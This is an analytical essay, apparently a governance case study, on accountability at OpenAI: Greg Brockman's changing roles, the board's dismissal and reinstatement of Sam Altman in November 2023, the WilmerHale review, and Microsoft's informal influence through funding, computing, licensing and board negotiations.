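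Brockman was close to Altman, so questioning him might well have alerted Altman. Sutskever had kept the memo on Altman from the full board because he feared that Altman, if he knew of the discussions, would "find a way to make them disappear". In an ordinary reporting line, a manager raises a complaint with the employee, who can deny it or explain. Brockman's seat on the board made that difficult. It protected him from his manager, but it also gave colleagues who wanted to act against him a reason to do so behind his back.

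### The board's remedy of November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chair and as a board member. Peters (2023) wrote in The Verge that day that Brockman would keep his job and report to the chief executive.

On paper, this removed the loop. Brockman would still have reported to Murati, but she would have answered directly to a board that included neither him nor Altman. If he disagreed with her, he could have appealed only to the directors who had just removed him. Those directors could take away his seat themselves because the board belonged to a nonprofit.

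The plan lasted a few hours. Brockman testified that he learned of his removal in an eight-minute call and that nobody gave him a reason, according to The Verge's trial coverage, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*, a summary of a Business Insider report, says he decided to leave as soon as he hung up. He announced it the same day with the words "based on today's news, i quit".

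The directors could take away Brockman's board seat and title, but they couldn't make him continue the engineering work they wanted to keep. He testified that he expected to start a new AI company with Altman, and that several colleagues who had resigned with him began planning it. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, called to ask whether something terrible had happened. Brockman said no, and setting up the new venture inside Microsoft became another possibility. A board that demotes someone with alternatives like these needs his consent to keep him, and an eight-minute call without reasons was a poor way to get it.

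Brockman told the court that the board's actions had felt wrong to him, "Wrongly conceived, wrongly executed." His objection to the execution is strong, because by his account he never got the chance to explain himself, which Bovens's definition requires. It is less clear that the directors were wrong to remove him from the board. When Altman returned later that month, Brockman returned too, as president but not as a director, and he worked there for years afterward. He was evidently willing to do the job without a board seat, though he had refused to do it without Altman. If the directors had ended his dual role separately from Altman's dismissal, and told him why, he might have stayed.

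### From coding to running the company

Brockman went on sabbatical in August 2024. *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reported this among several senior departures. By November 2025 he was back and reported to Altman. *OpenAI* (Palazzolo and Muppidi), an organisation chart published by The Information, named him as an example of a key player who was not immediately at the top of the chart. The March 2026 version (Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy) added that he spent most of his time writing code. OpenAI then had roughly 4,500 employees, and Brockman, one of its most powerful people, had no large department of his own.

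That changed within a few months. In April 2026 Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy, who ran the product business, went on medical leave, and Brockman began leading product strategy. His authority over products was informal for about a month, until a memo he sent staff in May made the role official. Tokenfeed's *OpenAI reorganizes again this time with a single agentic vision* summarises The Verge's report on the memo. When Simo left for good in July, Brockman also took over the ChatGPT business, as PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo's Departure* (2026) reported. Palazzolo's July 16 chart still described him as mostly writing code.

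Other departures widened his role further. Brad Lightcap, a former chief operating officer, had passed some of his duties to Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer. Both left in August, and some of those duties then fell to Brockman. According to Parekh's (2026) summary of another Verge article, a reorganisation of the revenue business gave him nearly all of OpenAI's commercial operation, and he now answers only to Altman. The Verge counted four arms of the company, including consumer products, infrastructure and advertising, and reported that he ran all four. Altman was focusing on research, long-term direction and the planned stock-market listing.

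| Period | Brockman's role | Manager | Board seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to November 17, 2023 | President and board chairman | Murati | Yes |
| The board's plan of November 17, 2023 | President | The chief executive, at first Murati | No |
| November 2025 to April 2026 | President, mostly writing code | Altman | No |
| From May 2026 | President, running products and later most operations | Altman | No |

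Brockman presented the changes as a shift in corporate focus. In Axios's *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), one anonymous source called him "a founder in founder mode", and another said people thought the underperforming leaders who left should have gone sooner. When asked about the turnover on CNBC, Brockman said that OpenAI had had different sets of leaders in different eras and that he and Altman were constants.

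### More accountable, or only more powerful?

Brockman's formal post has made it easier to say who is responsible. If he changed another manager's project in 2023, that manager still had to answer for the result, whereas Altman and the investors now know that Brockman is responsible if ChatGPT loses customers. He also has to make decisions that are bound to disappoint someone. The clearest example is allocating computing power, since The Verge noted that research and product teams both want more of it than OpenAI has.

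Brockman also no longer oversees his own manager's boss. Altman can dismiss him without worrying about his vote on the board, and the board can question Altman about Brockman without Brockman chairing it. However, this improvement came when he lost his board seat in 2023. The posts he gained in 2026 did not add a new body that could question him.

Brockman gained a good deal of power. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* reports that in August he called Dresser, who had been in her job for eight months, to tell her that her time at OpenAI was coming to an end. No report suggests that he dismissed her for criticising him, but executives who might want to warn the directors about him now know that he can end their careers at OpenAI. In 2023 the directors had learned of trouble from Murati, who managed Brockman and saw Altman regularly,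 but nobody now holds a similar position between the two men.

In practice, his accountability depends heavily on Altman, who has reasons not to press him. Field argued that Altman came to trust Brockman more after Brockman resigned in 2023, and now treats him as an extension of himself. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, a chief executive who hands over daily operations is more likely to approve what his deputy proposes. Dismissal would not end Brockman's financial interest in the company, either. He testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, making him one of OpenAI's largest individual shareholders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

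The clearest sign that anyone at OpenAI could make Brockman change course concerns his political giving. He and his wife promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums) that opposes candidates who favour stricter regulation of AI. By June 2026 they had given $25 million. That month, Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported, citing one employee, that staff had confronted OpenAI's head of global affairs about the company's links to the group. OpenAI published a post distancing itself from the group on June 1. Altman has said that Brockman's political giving is personal.

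Four months later the New York Times reported that Brockman would not pay the rest (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, drew on internal Slack messages and credited the staff. The super PAC had also attracted intense criticism from outside, so pressure from employees may not have been the only cause. The employees had no right to question Brockman about his donations and no power to remove him, so they too were using informal authority, in this case over someone above them. It worked on a matter the press was already covering, but most decisions about products and computing power get far less attention.

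## The removal and return of Sam Altman, November 2023

OpenAI's staff had forced a much larger retreat in November 2023, when almost all of them threatened to leave unless the board took back Sam Altman. That June, Altman had told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important," presenting the directors' authority over him as a safeguard. They fired him on Friday, November 17, and by the following Tuesday they had agreed to reinstate him. The philosopher Toby Ord said afterwards, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad," as Guest and Meaker reported in *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (2023). The directors did have the legal right to dismiss him and enough votes to do so, and no court ever found fault with what they did.

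### How the board shrank from nine to six

OpenAI's directors filled their own vacancies, so a seat depended on whom the existing members knew, trusted or needed. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, which helped the foundation's head, Holden Karnofsky, get a seat on the board. He left in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded the rival company Anthropic. He recommended Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, and she joined late that year. The foundation therefore still had influence over the seat after its grant ended, but only because the other directors accepted Karnofsky's suggestion.

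Nine people sat on the board at the start of 2023.

| Director | Main occupation | What happened in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Lost his post and seat on November 17; returned as chief executive only |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI's president | Lost his seat on November 17; returned as president only |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI's chief scientist | Voted to dismiss Altman, then to reinstate him; left the board |
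| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Voted to dismiss Altman; stayed on the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Voted to dismiss Altman; left the board |
| Helen Toner | AI policy researcher at Georgetown University | Voted to dismiss Altman; left the board |
| Reid Hoffman | Investor and co-founder of LinkedIn | Left in March |
| Shivon Zilis | Executive at Musk's company Neuralink | Left in March |
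| Will Hurd | Former congressman | Left in July |

The last three left for unrelated reasons. Hoffman had investments in other AI companies, Zilis had a conflict of interest involving Musk, and Hurd was running for president. Nobody replaced them before November.

In his 2025 deposition for *Musk v. Altman*, Sutskever said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, though he rejected the word "planning" because it had not seemed feasible. He had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The four directors who voted against Altman in November were a majority of the six-member board, but would have been one vote short on the earlier board of nine. They might have found a fifth vote in Zilis, who testified that she too had come to worry about Altman's candour, but Sutskever did not think he had the votes until she and two other directors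 left.

The majority remained fragile. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper on AI safety that mentioned criticism of OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Altman asked to speak to her about it. According to her testimony, as reported by Local News Matters, he was worried about its contents while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Sutskever thought that publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at least once said he supported her leaving. Within weeks he voted with her to remove Altman. If she had left, Altman's critics would have outnumbered him and Brockman by three to two, and any one critic could have saved him by changing sides.

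### Karnofsky's disputed vote

Directors in the minority can at least leave a record of their disagreement, but it is unclear whether Karnofsky did. In 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company beneath the nonprofit. Its investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, 100 times for the earliest, and any further returns would go to the nonprofit. Karnofsky objected that the plan severely undervalued the nonprofit's share. "I can't do that in good faith," he said, according to a 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*.

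Farrow and Marantz reported that, according to notes made at the time, Karnofsky voted against the plan. A lawyer for the board then warned that his dissent "might be a flag to investigate further" whether the structure was legitimate. The official minutes list him as abstaining, apparently without his consent. The reporters called this a potential falsification of business records. OpenAI replied that several employees remember him abstaining, and gave the reporters the minutes.

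The minutes can't be used to settle a dispute about their own accuracy, and the employees work for a company with an interest in the answer. The notes may be better evidence, depending on who took them and why. The plan would have passed either way, so the difference matters mostly to people who read the record later, such as a state attorney general checking whether the charity received a fair price. A vote against could only mean that a director thought the deal was wrong, while an abstention could also mean that Karnofsky was undecided or was keeping out of a decision affecting his brother-in-law, Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI.

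### What the directors did not know

By 2023 the directors were more worried about what Altman left out of his reports to them. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure when she joined in 2018. But the structure relied on OpenAI's leaders to keep the board informed, and she came to have "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

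The best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said in an interview that Hetzner covered in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024). In her deposition, she said this had not surprised her because she was used to the board not being well informed. She had concluded from such episodes that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role", according to Lopatto. The ChatGPT launch on its own is weak evidence of concealment, because OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview and few people there expected it to become a hit.

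The Microsoft test in India is more serious. OpenAI and Microsoft had created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review risky models before release, but Microsoft gave users in India an early version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, without completing that review. Farrow and Marantz reported that an employee took McCauley aside as she was leaving a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. She did not, although Altman had spent many hours briefing the directors. Toner also testified that she learned only afterwards that Microsoft had released a version without approval. Microsoft broke the rule, so the complaint about Altman is that he did not tell the board. It is still a strong complaint, because the directors could not judge whether the safety process worked if nobody told them when it failed.

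Witnesses gave conflicting accounts of whether GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, went through a safety review. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had cleared the model to skip the safety board, and that this was not true. She checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's general counsel, and then made sure the model was reviewed, according to TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety*. Toner testified that OpenAI released the model without a review and that Altman told the board the model did not need one. Both could be right if the review came after the release, but neither account mentions that. Sutskever had included the episode in his memo to the directors under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". In 2025 he admitted that he did not know whether the model had been reviewed, or whether Altman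 had been for or against a review.

Murati was the executive in charge of the technology, so she was probably better placed than Toner to know whether the review took place. Her account would weaken the claim that an unreviewed model reached the public, but not her allegation about Altman's honesty. It also means that at least one director may have been mistaken about a recent and important fact when voting to dismiss him.

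Altman testified that he disagreed with the witnesses who had called him deceptive, and described himself as "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that under cross-examination he would not concede that the directors had fired him for lying, and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. His explanation could explain any one of these episodes, but it fits the whole series less well, because in each case the directors knew less than they should have about something OpenAI had done or was about to do.

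### A private promise to resign

Altman had also made an arrangement about his own removal that most directors did not know about. According to Farrow and Marantz, he agreed with Brockman and Sutskever that he would become chief executive and would resign if they both ever thought it necessary. All three men confirmed to the reporters that the pact existed. Altman disputed that it was a bargain, saying he had taken the job only because others asked him to. Brockman called it informal and said that Altman had told them, unprompted, that "he'd step down if we ever both asked him to". He said that he and Sutskever had objected to the idea, but that Altman had insisted on it for "purely altruistic" reasons.

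The other directors were alarmed when they eventually learned that their chief executive had in effect chosen a "shadow board". Their concern was reasonable even if Brockman's account is right. Choosing and dismissing a chief executive is a board's most important task, and two directors had an understanding with Altman about it that the others could not take into account.

The pact gave nobody any legal power, since no bylaw or contract backed it. Sutskever and Brockman both had to make the request, so either could block it by keeping quiet. In November 2023 Sutskever wanted Altman to go and Brockman did not, so Altman never had to decide whether to keep his word. If the promise had any effect before then, it may have been to make Sutskever and Brockman feel that they could deal with a problem privately instead of bringing it to the board.

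### The memo on Altman

Sutskever went to the independent directors instead. He testified that after several conversations one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He put together 52 pages and sent them to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner by disappearing email because he feared a leak. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the right response was to dismiss Altman.

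Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported Sutskever's later court testimony that he had spent about a year collecting the evidence, and that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". The screenshots, which came largely from Murati, are better evidence than rumour because they show what somebody wrote. But a selection made by one person in a dispute may omit messages that favour the other side.

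Some of the memo's claims had even weaker support. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, but he did not ask Lightcap about it. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, has disputed the New Yorker's account of that departure. Sutskever also did not speak to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, or to the head of human resources about her presence at Murati's meetings with Altman. He suggested in the memo that the directors talk to two senior researchers, but never learned whether any director did.

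Some of the 2023 case against Altman did not come through Murati. Sutskever experienced one episode himself, when Altman told him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. The directors had also learned things late themselves. Dario Amodei had reached a similar view before he left OpenAI in 2020, writing in private notes that "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." Amodei now runs a competitor, but he wrote the notes years before anyone prepared the 2023 case, and he and Sutskever were never close.

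Farrow and Marantz found no single decisive piece of evidence in either Sutskever's documents or Amodei's. They describe many small alleged deceptions, such as offering two people the same job or giving contradictory accounts of who would appear on a live stream, and a reader might dismiss any one of them. This is perhaps the most important fact about the evidence, because a director who has watched such incidents accumulate for years may reasonably stop trusting a chief executive but be unable to explain why in a paragraph that would persuade the company's staff.

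### The dismissal and the silence that followed

The four directors voted unanimously to remove Altman, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). A summary of The Verge's article *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* dates the vote to November 16. Altman learned of it on a video call the next day. In a short public statement that gave no examples, the board wrote that after a "deliberative review process" it had found him "not consistently candid in his communications" with directors.

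The directors gave little explanation in private either. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning and testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors he spoke to. He called the episode "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. Even Murati, the board's interim chief executive, had to press the directors for more. Meanwhile, McCauley heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them, "There's been an evil coup." Employees knew both men, but many had never met the board, which had given them only one carefully worded sentence.

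The board likely stayed silent partly because the evidence would have identified Murati. Toner testified that Murati and Sutskever supplied the documents behind the decision. Publishing them would have shown the staff that the new interim chief executive had helped build the case against her predecessor. By then, Murati was also in touch with Altman about his possible return. When he texted her to ask whether things were going "directionally good or bad", she answered, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026, quoting trial exhibits). The board had relied on her for both its evidence and its succession plan, and it could defend neither once she stopped supporting the decision.

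Within days, the directors replaced Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. Nobody disputed their right to do so, but they could not make the staff work for the person they appointed.

People on one call told Farrow and Marantz that the directors pressed Altman to acknowledge a pattern of deception, and that he replied, "I can't change my personality." Altman told the reporters he did not remember saying it. He has testified that he was angry and hurt and did not at first want to return. But Farrow and Marantz report that he set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house in San Francisco, and that his phone records showed more than 12 hours of calls a day.

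### Where the pressure came from

More than 750 of OpenAI's about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft unless the directors stepped down and brought Altman back. The threat was believable because Microsoft had offered them all jobs. Aghion and Tirole left quitting out of the basic version of their model, but at OpenAI the threat of it decided the outcome. The directors controlled the company through a nonprofit, but the company's value lay largely in people who could work elsewhere the following week.

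The staff also had money at stake. Part of their pay was equity, and investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy some of it from them at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Thrive's founder, Josh Kushner, is a close ally of Altman. A long crisis would have endangered the sale and could have made their remaining equity almost worthless. Nobody can say how many signed for this reason. Many admired Altman or were bewildered by the lack of an explanation, and once most of a team had signed, refusing took some courage. But even employees who had no opinion of Altman stood to lose money from his dismissal.

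Sutskever, whose own stake was large, said in his deposition that he was not worried about losing it that weekend. His lawyer would not let him say what it was worth at the time. In court he put its value at about $5 billion in November 2025 and $7 billion in May 2026.

OpenAI's executives gave the directors a similar warning in person. Sutskever described a meeting at which they said that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her reading of the nonprofit's purpose is defensible, because OpenAI's founding documents committed it to benefiting humanity, which does not necessarily require the company to survive. But it was a disastrous reply to people who feared for their life's work, especially from a director who had not told them what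 Altman had done. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but said that at that point his answer was "definitely" no.

On the weekend after the dismissal, the directors briefly considered a merger with Anthropic. Toner told the others about the proposal, under which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever did not know which company had approached the other. He recalled a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei in which Anthropic was enthusiastic but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. He was very unhappy about the idea, but he said the other directors were much more open to it and Toner seemed the most supportive. At the deposition Eddy, for OpenAI, pointed out that Toner was connected to Open Philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy to Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband. These ties don't show that Toner acted for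 Anthropic. But if the merger had gone ahead, the staff would have had an obvious reason to suspect that the dismissal had been meant to help a competitor.

Sutskever then changed sides. On Monday, November 20, he said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, and he threatened to quit unless the board resigned, as Hetzner and Ivanova reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (2023). He later said in court that he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his reversal "a Hail Mary". It badly weakened the other directors' position, but they still had a majority. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, and D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could have outvoted him three to one. They gave in because the company would not have been worth controlling if nearly all its staff left.

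### The settlement

Altman testified that for him to come back, the old board had to leave, and that he wanted a new one that was "stable" and "would work with me". Under the agreement of November 21, Sutskever, McCauley and Toner gave up their seats, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined the board.

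The departing directors won some concessions. Neither Altman nor Brockman regained a board seat, one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman stayed, and the new board promised an independent review. But Altman had helped decide who would supervise him next. The new directors had the same legal power to remove him as the old ones, and they had just seen three of the four directors who used it leave the board.

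### Inexperience, poor execution or an unenforceable structure

Some participants blame the reversal on the directors' inexperience. Sutskever said in his deposition that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". Contrary to one press report, he had not expected employees to cheer, but he had not thought they would "feel strongly either way", a serious misjudgement by someone who worked with them every day. Eddy tried to show that Toner and McCauley were remote from the company by asking where they lived and how often they attended meetings in person. Nadella's phrase "amateur city" fits the same explanation. But Eddy and Nadella both represented companies that wanted Altman back, and Sutskever had sat on the board longer than Toner or McCauley. D'Angelo, who ran a company himself, voted the same way as they did. Inexperience accounts well for the thin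 public statement and the failure to interview witnesses, but it has little bearing on whether Altman deserved to be removed.

Toner and McCauley thought that he did. McCauley testified about "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behaviour and a "toxic culture" in which others copied it. Toner's reasons included Altman's lack of candour and his "resistance to board oversight". The trial strengthened their case considerably, because four people who had worked with Altman, two of them executives he had promoted or helped recruit, described him under oath as dishonest or deceptive. Their accounts are not fully independent, because much of what Sutskever knew came from Murati. The four also did not all draw the same conclusion. According to Bensinger and Babu, Murati testified that Altman was "creating chaos" by telling different people opposite things, but she wanted him to remain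 chief executive and thought that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" without him.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers had hired, gave the directors some support in principle when he testified that a nonprofit's board may properly fire a chief executive who is not advancing its mission, and that it should not tolerate unreliable information from him. He estimated that Musk's side had paid him between $300,000 and $375,000, and his opinion rested on facts that Musk's lawyers asked him to assume. Still, the point is hardly controversial, since a board has to be able to believe its chief executive to do its job, even if his decisions turn out well.

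Ord's remark suggests a third explanation, that no board could have enforced the structure. OpenAI had promised its staff equity, taken $13 billion in commitments from Microsoft and built its public image around Altman. Each of these gave someone a reason to resist his removal and the means to do it. On this view, more experienced directors would have handled the removal better but still failed. The testimony about the pressure on the board supports this explanation, especially the fact that three directors gave in while they still held a majority.

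These explanations are hard to choose between because a better process would also have been risky. To gather first-hand evidence, the directors would have had to question Kwon, Lightcap and others who reported to Altman. To secure Microsoft's support, they would have had to tell Nadella. Any of these people might have told Altman, and Sutskever feared that Altman would then make the discussions disappear. The secrecy that ruined the dismissal was therefore partly a rational response to Altman's influence. But that influence did not require the directors to stay silent once Altman knew. They could have given the staff two or three documented examples, with Murati's consent, or at least secured her firm support before appointing her. The evidence best supports the view that the directors had reasonable grounds for removing Altman but prepared poorly, and that even good preparation might not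 have been enough at OpenAI. The stronger claim that no board could have succeeded remains unproven, because OpenAI's directors tried only once.

### The WilmerHale review

On December 8, 2023, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the removal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm's lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board. The review covered the management and governance problems that the old directors had heard about and others that the lawyers found.

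WilmerHale's lawyers concluded that the old board's statement of November 17 had accurately given its decision and reasons, and that the directors had dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him. They also concluded that the directors had acted too hastily, without warning important stakeholders, investigating fully or letting Altman respond. The directors had believed that dismissing him would ease the management problems and had not expected it to destabilise the company. Sutskever gave a closely matching account of all this a year and a half later.

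WilmerHale found that the decision to remove Altman "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", yet Toner and McCauley both testified at length about safety reviews. Both accounts can be true if the directors were troubled mainly by what Altman had told them about the reviews, and less by any danger from the models themselves. But a reader who saw only the summary would not guess that safety had come up at all. WilmerHale also found that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Since a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even when his conduct does not mandate removal, this finding leaves open whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

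The new board nonetheless expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman and gave Altman back his board seat. Taylor said the board had "unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI". Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the investigation. But he said he was too far removed from it to judge its quality.

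WilmerHale reportedly did not write a report. Its lawyers briefed the committee orally, and the public received only OpenAI's summary. Many current and former employees told Farrow and Marantz that they were shocked by how little the company disclosed. Mowshowitz, an open critic of Altman, calls the review "mostly fake". He takes the New Yorker's reporting to mean that the investigators looked only at narrow claims about possible crimes. OpenAI described a much wider scope, and outsiders cannot check which account is right without a written report.

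In his defence, Altman told Farrow and Marantz that he believed all the directors who joined after his reinstatement had received the oral briefings. An unnamed person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Some board members said that doubts about the review might make another investigation necessary. A company may also have an ordinary legal reason to avoid a written report, because opponents in a lawsuit may demand a copy, and OpenAI had good reason to expect lawsuits. But an oral briefing informs only the people who attend it, so a director who joined later and wanted to know why four predecessors had stopped trusting Altman would have had to rely on the memories of colleagues who had already declared their full confidence in him.

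## Microsoft's influence at OpenAI without a board vote

Microsoft had no vote on the board that dismissed Altman, but its job offers made the staff's threat to leave believable. Earlier in 2023, Altman had told the US Senate that Microsoft "has no board seat and does not control OpenAI". That was accurate but incomplete. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later concluded that Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI's commercial policy since 2019, and Microsoft agreed.

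Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 agreements with OpenAI gave it the right to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, according to the CMA's decision, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Microsoft never used the right, and the 2023 agreements left it out. Microsoft's and OpenAI's boards shared a member for over three years, as staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) noted in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). That member, Reid Hoffman, owed duties to OpenAI as a director, which Microsoft did not.

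### Five levers

Microsoft paid OpenAI in instalments of $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). An investor who pays in instalments has more left to withhold than one who pays everything at once. Each instalment came with new agreements that replaced the old ones, so OpenAI renegotiated its terms whenever it needed more money. The CMA found that Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to "exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy".

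Much of the money was tied to Microsoft's second source of influence, computing capacity. OpenAI committed to spending billions of dollars on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Until January 2025 Microsoft was also its exclusive supplier, so OpenAI needed Microsoft's permission to get computing power elsewhere. According to the CMA, this meant Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI. It also affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds.

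The third lever was intellectual property. Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, with some exceptions, including AGI. Such a licence means the investor loses less if the partnership collapses. During the November 2023 crisis, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in an interview quoted by FTC staff that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". Microsoft already had access to the technology and the computers, so it needed only OpenAI's staff, whom it was offering to hire.

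Consent rights gave Microsoft formal authority over certain deals. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about collaborating with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, although the CMA's published decision does not establish that Microsoft blocked it. Apple also approached OpenAI that year about adding ChatGPT features to its devices, and the CMA concluded that Microsoft seemed content with a deal between Apple and OpenAI. Counting refusals would understate Microsoft's influence, since OpenAI staff may drop a proposal they expect Microsoft to reject.

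Microsoft's last source of influence was the joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review. The board gave Microsoft a say in OpenAI's releases and was also meant to let OpenAI check Microsoft's use of its models. That check failed when GPT-4 was tested in India without review. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a summary of the New Yorker investigation, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that the model was not a huge risk but that OpenAI needed to set "strong precedents" for more powerful ones, as TechCrunch reported in *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. A joint board has little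 force if one partner can ignore it without consequences, and OpenAI was badly placed to penalise the company that supplied its money and computers.

### Nadella's part in November 2023

Microsoft did not cause Altman's dismissal. The CMA found that Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the public announcement. Within 24 hours, Microsoft had a backup plan to bring OpenAI's top executives and much of its staff into a new organisation under it, according to The American Bazaar's account of Nadella's testimony.

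On the evening of Sunday, November 19, Nadella announced in a post that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft with some of their colleagues to lead a new research team. He promised them "the resources needed for their success" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). The next day he said, "Surprises are bad," and signalled that Microsoft wanted changes in OpenAI's governance, but left open whether it would seek board seats (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*). On Tuesday morning Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, publicly confirmed that Microsoft would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to join.

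Nadella denied in court that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement, according to People Matters. Whether or not he did, Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees put pressure on the directors. The offer was a sensible precaution for Microsoft, which would keep the talent it had paid for if OpenAI collapsed. But it also made a collapse more likely, because employees could resign without losing their salaries or colleagues.

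By Tuesday, November 21, Altman was negotiating his return and discussing a new board by text message with Nadella, Scott and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. None of the four was an OpenAI director at the time. GeekWire, a technology news site, reported on the messages in May 2026, when the court released the board candidates' names.

Scott wrote "strong, strong no" about Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. He suggested Bing Gordon, a games executive, but Nadella pointed out that Gordon had ties to Amazon. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to both because of their links to Microsoft's AI competitors. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board. Altman eventually proposed Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. Smith called Summers "so mercurial" and too risky. Altman defended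 the choice as necessary to save the company and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night, and Summers got the seat.

Microsoft did not choose the board, and it lost the argument about Summers. The messages don't show that Greene or Gordon would otherwise have had a chance. But one of Freeman's tests for informal power is whose approval people seek before deciding, and Altman was seeking Microsoft's. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of Nadella's candidates had a background in safety, Nadella said he did not think safety had been the problem. He wanted directors with "the right sort of maturity".

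The CMA reached a similar view from internal documents. It described Microsoft as "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of these events, because Altman, his executives and the staff all contributed to the pressure. It also thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support.

### The observer seat

In December 2023 Microsoft gained the right to appoint a non-voting observer to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. An observer can attend meetings and read board papers, and so learn what the directors are considering before they decide. A persuasive observer may also influence the discussion, especially one who represents the company's largest investor.

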